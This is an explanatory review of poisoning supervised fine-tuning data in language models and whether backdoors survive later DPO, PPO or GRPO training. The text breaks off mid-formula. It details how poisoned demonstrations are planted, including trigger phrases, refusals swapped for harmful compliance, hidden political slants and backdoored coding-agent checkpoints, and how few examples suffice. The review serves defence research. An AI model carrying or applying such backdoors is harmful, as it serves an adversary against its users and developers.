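# Poisoned fine-tuning data in language models and whether its effects survive later alignment training

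## How chat models are trained after pretraining, and what poisoned demonstrations are

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer requests. It begins as a base model, which learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large set of documents during pretraining. A base model may well continue a question with another question, so developers train it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers to example prompts. Each pair of prompt and answer is called a demonstration. Later alignment stages raise the probability of answers that people, other models or automatic checks score highly.

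Data poisoning means planting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. An adversary who gets harmful demonstrations into SFT can change the model that stage produces. But developers usually train that model further before release, and researchers disagree about how much of the poisoning's effect remains by then.

### One prompt, from demonstration to reward

The standard sequence of stages goes back to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Suppose one of the prompts is a question about getting red wine out of a wool carpet. A hired contractor writes a good answer: blot the stain, then dab it with cold water and a little mild soap. SFT makes that answer more probable by lowering the loss

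$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, $D$ is the set of demonstrations and $\pi$ is the model. The model gives the whole answer probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the demonstrations. The second form splits the answer into tokens (words or pieces of words), where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is zero if the model gives the demonstrated answer probability 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

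No term in this formula measures whether $y$ is true or safe. If the demonstration recommends bleach, which ruins wool, training makes the model more likely to recommend bleach. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as imitation of an expert, with results that depend heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

Next come preferences. The SFT model writes several answers to the carpet question and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. These pairs train a reward model $r$, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between the numbers and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller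 prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training lowers

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of preference pairs. Only the difference between two scores matters. In InstructGPT the reward model itself started as an SFT model with its output layer replaced, so the judge and the model it judges can share an ancestor that learned from the same demonstrations.

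The last stage in the classic sequence is reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model now writes its own answers to the carpet question, the reward model scores them, and training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$X$ is the collection of training prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the answers come from the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the answers of the model in training. An answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model loses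 about $3\beta$ points of reward, where $\beta$ is chosen by the developer. The penalty stops the model from drifting toward strange text that the reward model scores too highly. If someone poisoned the demonstrations, though, the penalty measures distance from a poisoned model.

PPO works toward this goal in small steps. It raises an answer's probability if the reward is higher than a second network, the value model, predicted, and lowers it if the reward is lower. It also limits the incentive to move far in one update. For InstructGPT, the three stages used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and the PPO prompts had no human labels.

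### DPO, GRPO and the order of stages today

Training a reward model and then running PPO is costly and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, from which one can write the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the chat model on the pairs directly:

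$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim P}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The symbols are the same as before. Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer is under the model being trained than under the reference model. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability grows by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. In the carpet example, training on a pair that prefers soap to bleach makes the soap answer more probable and the bleach answer less probable. Unlike PPO, which trains on answers the model writes during training, DPO uses a fixed set of answers.

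Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps reinforcement learning and drops the value model. For one prompt the model writes a group of answers, which receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With four answers to a sum, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), the advantages are +1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches the model nothing about which answer is better.

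The original GRPO objective includes a KL penalty, but some later versions omit it; *AgentMath* (2025) does so to encourage exploration. The reward can come from fixed rules or from a learned reward model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as scoring answers by rule, without a learned reward model. That fits many current uses, but the DeepSeekMath team trained a reward model for GRPO, so using the algorithm does not guarantee that the scores are free of human preference data.

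Developers now combine these stages in many orders. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, document an open recipe from Amazon that begins with SFT on 9.01 million examples from public datasets. Six rounds of reinforcement learning follow, covering reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and the recipe ends with GRPO against an open reward model. They note that no stage before the last explicitly checks the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. A poisoned model could therefore go through six rounds of later training in which nobody scores the behaviour the adversary planted.

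Other recipes have no such last stage. Mellum2's developers follow SFT with reinforcement learning on automatic correctness checks and never train a reward model, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that preference tuning is often skipped entirely for reasoning and agent work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reverses the order for three of its models, applying SFT to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. If that SFT data contained poisoned demonstrations, the earlier reinforcement learning could not counteract them.

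The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 stay closer to the classic order, with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced the tendency to agree too readily with users through the OLMo 3 stages. The rate more than doubled during DPO and remained elevated through reinforcement learning. This is an example of a behaviour from one stage persisting through the next, but it is only an analogy for poisoned demonstrations because no adversary was involved and the change came from DPO rather than SFT.

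### What counts as a poisoned demonstration

A poisoned demonstration is one that an adversary planted or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues made theirs by taking examples whose correct answer was a refusal, adding a fixed phrase to the prompt, and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The model then learned from these pairs in the same way as from the unpoisoned ones.

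Honest mistakes are common. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, even with no adversary among them. Unlike poisoned demonstrations, which all push the model in the same direction, independent mistakes tend to push it in different directions and partly cancel. However, the SFT loss doesn't depend on why an error was made, so a bad guideline that leads every contractor into the same error can do the same damage as deliberate poison.

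Prompt injection happens after training, when hostile text appears in something the model processes, such as a web page or an email. It does not change the model's parameters, and its effect usually ends when the text is removed.

A user who fine-tunes a finished chat model on harmful examples does change its parameters, but the poison comes after alignment instead of before it. The fine-tuning tests in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) followed this order, since they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, both finished chat models. The tests give good evidence on how easily poison takes hold but none on whether it lasts through alignment, and Souly and colleagues list persistence through realistic post-training as an open question. Poisoned preference data enters after SFT. In *Universal Jailbreak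 Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) designed an attack in which a malicious annotator marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one but cannot write the answers.

Some poisoned data changes the model's behaviour only when the prompt contains a trigger, which may be a rare string, an ordinary phrase or the name of a place. A behaviour that appears with the trigger and is absent without it is called a backdoor. Poison without a trigger changes how the model answers ordinary prompts, perhaps by making its medical advice slightly worse or by biasing its product recommendations. A trigger hides the behaviour by making it rare, so an adversary who doesn't use one has to rely on the behaviour being too slight or too plausible for anyone to notice.

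### How researchers measure a backdoor

The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the poisoned behaviour. ASR alone can mislead, because a model that gives harmful answers to everything has an ASR of 100% and no backdoor. Researchers therefore also test clean prompts, which lack the trigger, and near-miss prompts, which contain something similar to it. Souly and colleagues ran all three tests on a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Their clean accuracy is the share of answers to clean prompts that stay in English, and their near-trigger accuracy is the same share for near-miss prompts. An adversary wants all three figures at 100%. Low near-trigger accuracy means the behaviour also appears on prompts the adversary didn't choose, where a user may discover it by accident.

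Measuring attack success also requires deciding which responses count as the poisoned behaviour. A change of language is easy to spot, but harmful compliance is harder to judge. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade it, while Sanderson and colleagues read the answers by hand and, as a further check, scored them with a reward model trained on clean data. Because the two papers used different grading methods, small differences between their attack success rates mean little.

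In the earlier carpet example, suppose an adversary planted demonstrations that recommend bleach whenever a carpet question mentions one small town. The numbers below are invented.

| Test prompts | Number | Bleach answers, unpoisoned model | Bleach answers, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, carpets included | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpet questions that mention a neighbouring town | 100 | 0 | 1 |
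| Carpet questions that mention the town | 100 | 0 | 96 |

A developer who runs only the test in the first row sees a clean accuracy of 100% for both models. The poisoned model also has a near-trigger accuracy of 99%, but its ASR is 96%. Even a large test can miss the poisoning. If one user question in a million is a carpet question that mentions the town, a random sample of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing at least one. Even if it did contain one, the developer would see a single bad answer among 10,000. Sanderson and colleagues found the same pattern in real experiments. Before any later training, their model had an ASR above 90% on triggered prompts but almost never gave harmful answers without the trigger.

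### Survival, suppression and erasure

Poisoning can have one of three outcomes after the later alignment stages. One is survival, which means the poison still has a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model that went through the same training. The effect need not be large. If the poisoned model misbehaves on 16 of 200 triggered prompts and the comparison model on 2, the poison has survived, even though an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% looks like a failed attack. The comparison is necessary because any chat model gives some bad answers, and a trigger phrase may provoke a few by itself.

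If a model's ASR matches the comparison model's, the poisoned behaviour may have been either suppressed or erased. Suppressed behaviour no longer appears in tests, but the model can regain it more easily than an unpoisoned model could learn it. That advantage is absent if the behaviour was erased. Repeating the same tests cannot distinguish suppression from erasure, because the results would be the same in either case.

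A relearning test can help show whether later training erased a backdoor or only suppressed it. Researchers train the two finished models, one poisoned earlier and one not, on the same fresh poisoned demonstrations in the same order, and count how many each needs before its ASR passes 50%. If the unpoisoned model needs 80 and the other needs 20, the later stages had only suppressed the behaviour. If both need about 80, the result favours erasure, though the test could have missed a small difference. Repeating the count with an unrelated trigger would check whether the once-poisoned model has become easier to corrupt in general. Sanderson and colleagues ran a related comparison, in which they gave the same poisoned preference data to models with and without earlier SFT poison. Because the fresh poison arrives during the alignment stage itself, their comparison can't separate how well a trace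 of the old backdoor outlasts clean training from how well two doses of poison work together.

One view is that the later stages remove the poison, because enough clean training overwrites the planted behaviour and leaves nothing to recover. Another is that the poison survives and the released model still shows the behaviour the adversary wanted. The third, which Sanderson and colleagues defend, is that the later stages suppress the poison, so the behaviour no longer appears in tests but is unusually easy to bring back.

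## How harmful demonstrations enter curated instruction data

Whether poison outlasts alignment training matters only if an adversary can get it into the SFT data. How hard that is depends on who writes the data. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* that developers commonly download public datasets or pay others to annotate examples, because collecting their own data is expensive.

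### Who writes the data

Contractors who write demonstrations, as InstructGPT's did, have the most direct access to the data because they decide what the model will imitate. An adversary could take such a job, bribe someone who has one, or run the company that supplies the workers. If forty people had shared InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 SFT prompts equally, each would have answered about 325, more than the 100 examples that one of the attacks below needed.

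Volunteer projects are easier to join. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that some let people sign up anonymously. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Super-NaturalInstructions, a large academic collection that encourages anyone to submit datasets.

Developers also merge public datasets in bulk. Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand of them, according to Wan and colleagues, and Rufus-Air's 9.01 million SFT examples all came from public sources. An adversary could publish a dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or add examples to one that developers already trust. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares such attacks to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils incidents, in which attackers hid malicious code in software that many organisations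 relied on. Its researchers think the AI supply chain is even more opaque, since people can inspect code but often treat huge datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes.

User conversations give an outsider less control. OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from customers, but its labellers wrote the answers, so a malicious customer could not have planted a harmful answer. Prompts alone can still do damage. Wan and colleagues built one version of their attack entirely from examples with correct answers, and they expect it to work even if the developer replaces those answers with new ones. If the developer takes in user data without anyone reading it, an attacker can plant wrong answers too.

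In many instruction datasets, another model writes the answers. Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. With no annotator to bribe, an adversary would have to tamper with the teacher model or change the file before training. But generating answers with a model also makes poisoned examples easier to produce, and two of the attacks below used a commercial model to write hundreds or thousands of fluent ones.

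### How much protection curation gives

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), which studies poisoned pretraining text, raises the objection that companies heavily curate their proprietary alignment data. But Souly and colleagues remark that an adversary could infiltrate outside contractors. Researchers have hardly studied how feasible that is.

The objection is strong where a company writes its demonstrations in-house and has someone check each one, but weak for a recipe like Rufus-Air's, because nobody is going to read nine million public examples closely. Outsiders can't tell which case most closed models resemble more.

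Attack research does little to settle how harmful demonstrations enter curated instruction data, because most studies assume the adversary can already alter the data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort adversaries by whether they can alter the training data, edit the model's weights, share a poisoned adapter (a small add-on to a model), or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. Yan and colleagues also assume the adversary can alter the data, but concede that the difficulty of accessing instruction data is a significant obstacle.

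*Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) cites real poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. It cites no case of someone planting demonstrations in a modern chat model's SFT data. In the experiments below, researchers poisoned their own copies of the data, so the results are good evidence of what an adversary could do after getting poisoned examples into the data, but almost no evidence of how often that happens.

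### From flipped labels to hidden instructions

The first of these studies, by Wan and colleagues, tried to make a model label negative texts as positive when they mentioned a fictional spy. They trained Tk-Instruct models, which are built on Google's T5, on about 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxic-language datasets. Five of the datasets included a total of 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of all the training data. Each was a negative text that mentioned the spy and was labeled "positive". They then tested the models on negative texts that mentioned the spy, using thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model labeled 92.8% of these texts positive, and its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

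In the version with correct labels, 100 examples produced an error rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. These examples could poison the model despite their correct labels because the researchers chose positive texts that named the spy often and that another model misread as negative. To fit them, the model in training has to attribute the positive label to some feature of the text, and the spy's name is the obvious candidate.

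Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the name appeared. This worked only when the poisoned examples were spread across many training tasks, so an attacker with access to just one or two datasets would have gained almost nothing. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. With all the poison in two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. With the poison spread across 36 tasks, scores fell by between 42.9 and 46 points.

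Both attacks make a model get things wrong. A month later, *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* studied answers that still read well but serve the adversary. In its method, AutoPoison, a second model answers ordinary questions with an extra instruction to either mention a brand or explain why it can't help. The poisoned demonstration pairs that answer with the original question, without the extra instruction. The researchers trained OPT models of 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples with answers from GPT-4, and poisoned between 1% and 10% of the examples.

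Mentions of McDonald's rose with the share of poisoned data. One model listed it first when asked for Sweden's most famous companies. Models trained on the refusal poison declined harmless questions and gave reasons. One refused to name the largest US state, citing a lack of access to real-time information. The poison had little effect on standard measures of fluency and coherence. Llama-2-7B, the newest model tested, resisted the brand poison better than two older models of similar size at poison shares of 5% or less.

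Xu and colleagues poisoned the instructions in classification prompts, whereas earlier attacks had altered the texts to be classified. They replaced the instruction, such as a request to judge a film review, in a small share of examples, as little as 1%, and left the texts and their correct labels unchanged. The model learned to associate the new instruction with one particular answer and gave that answer regardless of the text. On FLAN-T5, the average attack success rate over four datasets was 95%, compared with 46% for the best attack that altered the texts. Accuracy on clean prompts stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's.

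Two of their other results seem relevant to later alignment, but neither tests it directly. When they trained poisoned models again on one of the other datasets, the ASR stayed between 74% and 100%. This was more supervised training on a different task, without preferences or rewards, so it is weak evidence about DPO or PPO. They also poisoned two versions of Llama 2 70B: the base model and the chat model, which had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ASR on film reviews was 96.5% for the base model and 76.3% for the chat model. On hate speech it was 83.3% and 45.6%. The aligned model was harder to poison, but the poison came after alignment, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests.

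An attack on the instruction also requires someone to type that instruction. Yan and colleagues instead targeted ordinary users. They wanted the model to treat every question about a chosen topic as if it came with a hidden instruction, such as to be subtly negative about Joe Biden. They generated questions on the topic, had text-davinci-003 answer them with the hidden instruction attached, and then deleted the instruction. These pairs replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, or 1%. The table gives the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers that were negative about each topic.

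| Topic | Unpoisoned Alpaca | Extra questions on the topic with unslanted answers | AutoPoison with the same hidden instruction | Yan and colleagues' poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 0.5% | 10.5% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 4% | 34.5% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 8.5% | 22% | 32% |

The second column of figures shows that more training on the topic was not enough to change the model's tone. AutoPoison did worse because it attached the slant to random questions, few of which were about the topic. Yan and colleagues suspect that opinions on abortion were harder to shift because the pretraining text already contained so much about it.

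Much less poison also worked: 40% of answers about Biden were negative with 52 poisoned examples, and 26% were with 26 examples. Poisoning more than 1% of the data did not strengthen the effect, probably because some test questions ask for plain facts or a list of achievements and leave little room for criticism. The same method could make the model insert a fixed, harmless line into Python programs. At 1% poison it did so in 39.6% of its answers, but the effect only began at around 0.5%, so this behavior was harder to teach.

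Replacing refusals with compliance is a cruder method. Souly and colleagues used it in some of those tests and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data (see the next section). Sanderson and colleagues built their SFT poison the same way. Refusals can also weaken without an adversary. In tests by Li and colleagues, benign fine-tuning data alone damaged the safety training of some models, so the comparison with an unpoisoned model is especially important here.

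Most of these findings have held up. The exception is Wan and colleagues' report that larger models are easier to poison, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treated as a new concern because the field keeps building bigger models. The evidence was mixed from the start. In Wan and colleagues' own any-task attack, the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9 points, more than the 25 lost by the 11-billion-parameter model. Yan and colleagues found that going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to the negative slant and made the code insertion less effective. Li and colleagues, who ran a range of attacks under the same conditions in 2026, found that success depends heavily on the particular model and does not rise steadily with size. Attackers have also improved their methods, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes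 one that uses a model's gradients to search for triggers that need very little poisoned data.

### What a careful reader would notice

Curation means that somebody, or some program, looks at the examples. How much this helps depends on what the poisoned ones look like.

Low-quality answers are easy to catch. A reader will see that the label "positive" doesn't match a hostile review, and an answer of one random word looks broken. The reader may well blame carelessness, since honest labellers often disagree, but will still delete the example. The damage is also easy to see in the finished model. After the any-task attack, Tk-Instruct's answers to prompts with the trigger averaged two characters, compared with 27 for the unpoisoned model.

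Anyone who reads a demonstration of the model helping with a dangerous request will know that something is wrong. An adversary who plants such examples is relying on nobody reading them, which may be likely in a dataset of millions but unlikely in one of 13,000.

Subtly harmful answers are harder to catch, because a polite refusal or a brand name in a dinner suggestion breaks no rule that an annotator is likely to have. The AutoPoison paper measured the perplexity of clean and poisoned answers, where a lower score means the text is more predictable to a language model. The clean answers scored 3.90, the poisoned refusals 3.68 and the answers with a brand name 4.86, so the refusals were slightly more predictable than the real data. Yan and colleagues read their poisoned model's answers and found the bias hard to identify without consulting outside sources.

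Yan and colleagues' poisoned examples would probably look more suspicious together than one at a time. One critical answer about a politician is unremarkable, but someone who sorted the data by topic might notice several hundred that were almost all negative. An automatic grader may also detect problems that a person would miss. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's answers about Biden 5.3 out of 10, against 7.3 for the unpoisoned model, and filtering the training data by quality removed most of the poison in most of the tests.

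Poisoned examples are hardest to find by reading the answers when the answers are correct. In the correctly labelled version of Wan and colleagues' attack, and in all of Xu and colleagues' main attacks, each label is the one an honest annotator would have given. A reader would have to notice something odd about the instruction or the choice of texts.

The argument that curation will catch poisoned data is strongest for crude poison, and much weaker when an adversary knows that people will read the data and writes examples to get past them.

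### Poisoned data for coding agents

Recent work has turned to coding agents, which run commands and edit files as well as write text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, report for Microsoft that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause such agents to take malicious actions, including remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. A developer who starts from a poisoned checkpoint can inherit the backdoor even if their own data contains no bad examples, so inspecting that data would not reveal it.

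A demonstration for an agent can be a whole work session with many commands and edits, so a reviewer has far more to check than in a single paragraph. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, assembled its SFT data from about 2,400 tasks that a teacher model had solved correctly. It measured how well a backdoor hides by comparing the poisoned model with a clean one on two ordinary coding benchmarks, TerminalBench-Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Like any test on clean prompts, these benchmarks would miss the backdoor unless a task happened to contain the trigger.

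## Classical data poisoning, and how much poison it takes

An adversary who can get poisoned demonstrations into a dataset still needs enough of them to change the model. For years before chat models existed, researchers usually expressed the amount needed as a fraction of the training data. Experiments on language models have mostly contradicted the assumption that this fraction determines whether an attack works. Collecting more clean data lowers the fraction but may not protect the model, and one experiment from November 2026 found that it can make the poison stronger.

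### Moving a decision boundary

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a classifier that separates two groups of points by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on each side. The classifier learned to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1, from 100 images in the MNIST collection. The attacker added one image to this training set, initially a copy of a real digit with the wrong label. A program calculated how small changes to the image would affect the classifier's error on 500 other images, made the change that raised the error most, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. In the runs they showed, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. An ordinary image with the wrong label raised the error rate much less.

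One image in 100 is 1% of the data. A simple calculation suggests why the same image would matter less in a larger dataset. Suppose a classifier represents each group by its mean, the clean points in one group average 0, and an attacker places a fraction $e$ of all the points at distance $D$ in one direction. The new mean is

$$(1-e)\times 0 + e\times D = eD.$$

With 10 poisoned points among 1,000, all at distance 50, the mean moves by 0.5. If the developer collects 99,000 more clean points, the shift falls to 0.005. The attacker could make up for this by placing the poison 100 times further away, but points that far out are easy to spot. A filter that discards everything beyond distance $r$ prevents this by capping the shift at $er$.

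Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this kind of reasoning into an approximate guarantee. They calculated an upper bound on the error that any attack could cause when a developer removes outliers and then trains a simple classifier. One filter removes points too far from the centre of their class. Another measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. When the filters used the true centres, the guarantee was strong for two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, and the bounds were 7% and 10%.

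Film reviews were much harder to protect. On the IMDB dataset, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of features, many of them irrelevant to the task. Extra features help an attacker because they put clean points farther from the centre, so the filter has to allow more distant points. If each point has 10,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary clean point lies about 100 from the centre. As in the calculation above, an attacker who puts 3% of the data at that distance, all in the same direction, moves the mean by 3 standard deviations.

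A real developer doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them from data that may include the poison. In the example, the poison pulls the estimated centre toward itself, so the attacker can place points at distance $r/(1-e)$ instead of $r$. This hardly matters at 5% poison, but at 30% it adds 43% to the permitted distance. Steinhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern with a filter based on estimated centres. They could guarantee low error on the image datasets at 5% poison or less, but 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented attacks that used at most 3% poison and had to succeed against several different filters.

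### Hiding the behaviour behind a trigger

All these attacks make the classifier worse in general, so a developer who tests it may notice. Backdoors avoid this problem for the attacker. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to BadNets, a 2017 work on neural networks. Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker could plant a backdoor through the data, without access to the training process.

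Other attacks used only correct labels. Bowen and colleagues describe a basic version in which inputs of a certain kind are equally likely to belong to either of two classes. An attacker can add many genuine examples of these inputs from one class, and the model learns to expect that class. Wan and colleagues used a related trick in their correctly labelled sentiment examples.

Dilution works less well against a trigger. In a linear model with a feature $v$ that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, an example's effect on that feature's weight is proportional to $v$. Clean examples have $v = 0$, so they don't change the weight, no matter how many a developer adds. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, clean points pulled the mean back because they had a position on the same axis as the poison. In large networks, the same parameters process the trigger and everything else,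 so clean data can have some effect, but it still does little to correct the response to a rare trigger.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether a backdoor can outlast later training, which is close to the question about alignment. In their scenario, a developer downloads a language model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. Let $L_P$ be the loss on the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ the loss on the developer's task. For a small learning rate $\eta$, one step of fine-tuning changes the attacker's loss by about

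$$\Delta L_P \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}.$$

Each gradient is the direction that raises its loss fastest. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, so fine-tuning raises $L_P$ and weakens the backdoor. If they are at right angles, fine-tuning has almost no immediate effect on the backdoor. So whether clean training removes a backdoor depends on how much the two tasks conflict and how long the training lasts.

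Kurita and colleagues tested this on Google's BERT language model, using a backdoor that made it classify negative film reviews as positive when they contained rare trigger words. After three passes of clean fine-tuning, simple poisoning still worked 100% of the time in three of four settings. In the fourth, where the attacker had used a different set of film reviews to poison the model, the rate was 14.5%, compared with 4.2% for an unpoisoned model. Training the backdoor to avoid conflict between the poisoning and fine-tuning gradients raised the 14.5% to 99.8%. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) attributes the difference partly to where the backdoor is in the network, arguing that fine-tuning erases backdoors in the higher layers but leaves those in the first layers intact.

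### What carries over to demonstrations

Some of this applies directly to chat models. Researchers still test triggered and clean prompts separately. The warning about filters also holds, since a developer who relies on poisoned data to learn what normal data looks like may misjudge it.

The guarantees do not carry over to fine-tuning demonstrations, because Steinhardt and colleagues' filters measure how far a point lies from the centre of its class, and a demonstration has no class. Thousands of different answers to the carpet question would be acceptable, and they have no obvious centre. A developer could instead remove answers to which a language model assigns low probability, but that filter would have kept AutoPoison's refusals.

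A classifier's mistakes are also easy to count because each input has one correct label. A language model's slanted answer about a politician may contain no false statement, so the developer has to decide what counts as damage before measuring it.

The biggest difference between the classical setting and language models is the number of training stages. In Steinhardt and colleagues' setting, the developer trains the model once and then uses it. Kurita and colleagues added a second stage, but it was supervised training on labelled examples, so the classical results don't show how training on preferences or rewards affects a backdoor.

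### Counting examples instead of percentages

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their fraction of the training data. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, including documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

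Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to poisoned demonstrations. The data for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained ordinary requests with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests that included a trigger and were paired with compliant answers. In one pass of training, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

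They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service and found the same pattern. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn harmful compliance, but they could not determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish its fine-tuning method. When they taught it to switch from English to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

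One plausible reason is that a single pass over the data uses each example in one update, so extra clean examples put more updates between the poisoned ones without making the poisoned updates smaller. Lowering the learning rate does make each update smaller. On GPT-3.5-turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR of 80% from 20 to 90, a less than proportional increase of 4.5 times. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

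The position of the poison mattered too. Most tests mixed it evenly through the data. When Souly and colleagues put all of it at the end, with a constant learning rate, 100 examples still worked but 20 did not. Llama was also easier to poison at the end of a run of 1,000 examples than one of 10,000, so clean training beforehand seems to offer some protection. They have no good explanation for this. When the learning rate fell steadily toward zero, poison at the end had little effect. The next section covers clean data that comes after the poison.

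To summarise the Llama results, Souly and colleagues had a program search for a simple formula that fitted them. It found

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{b}},$$

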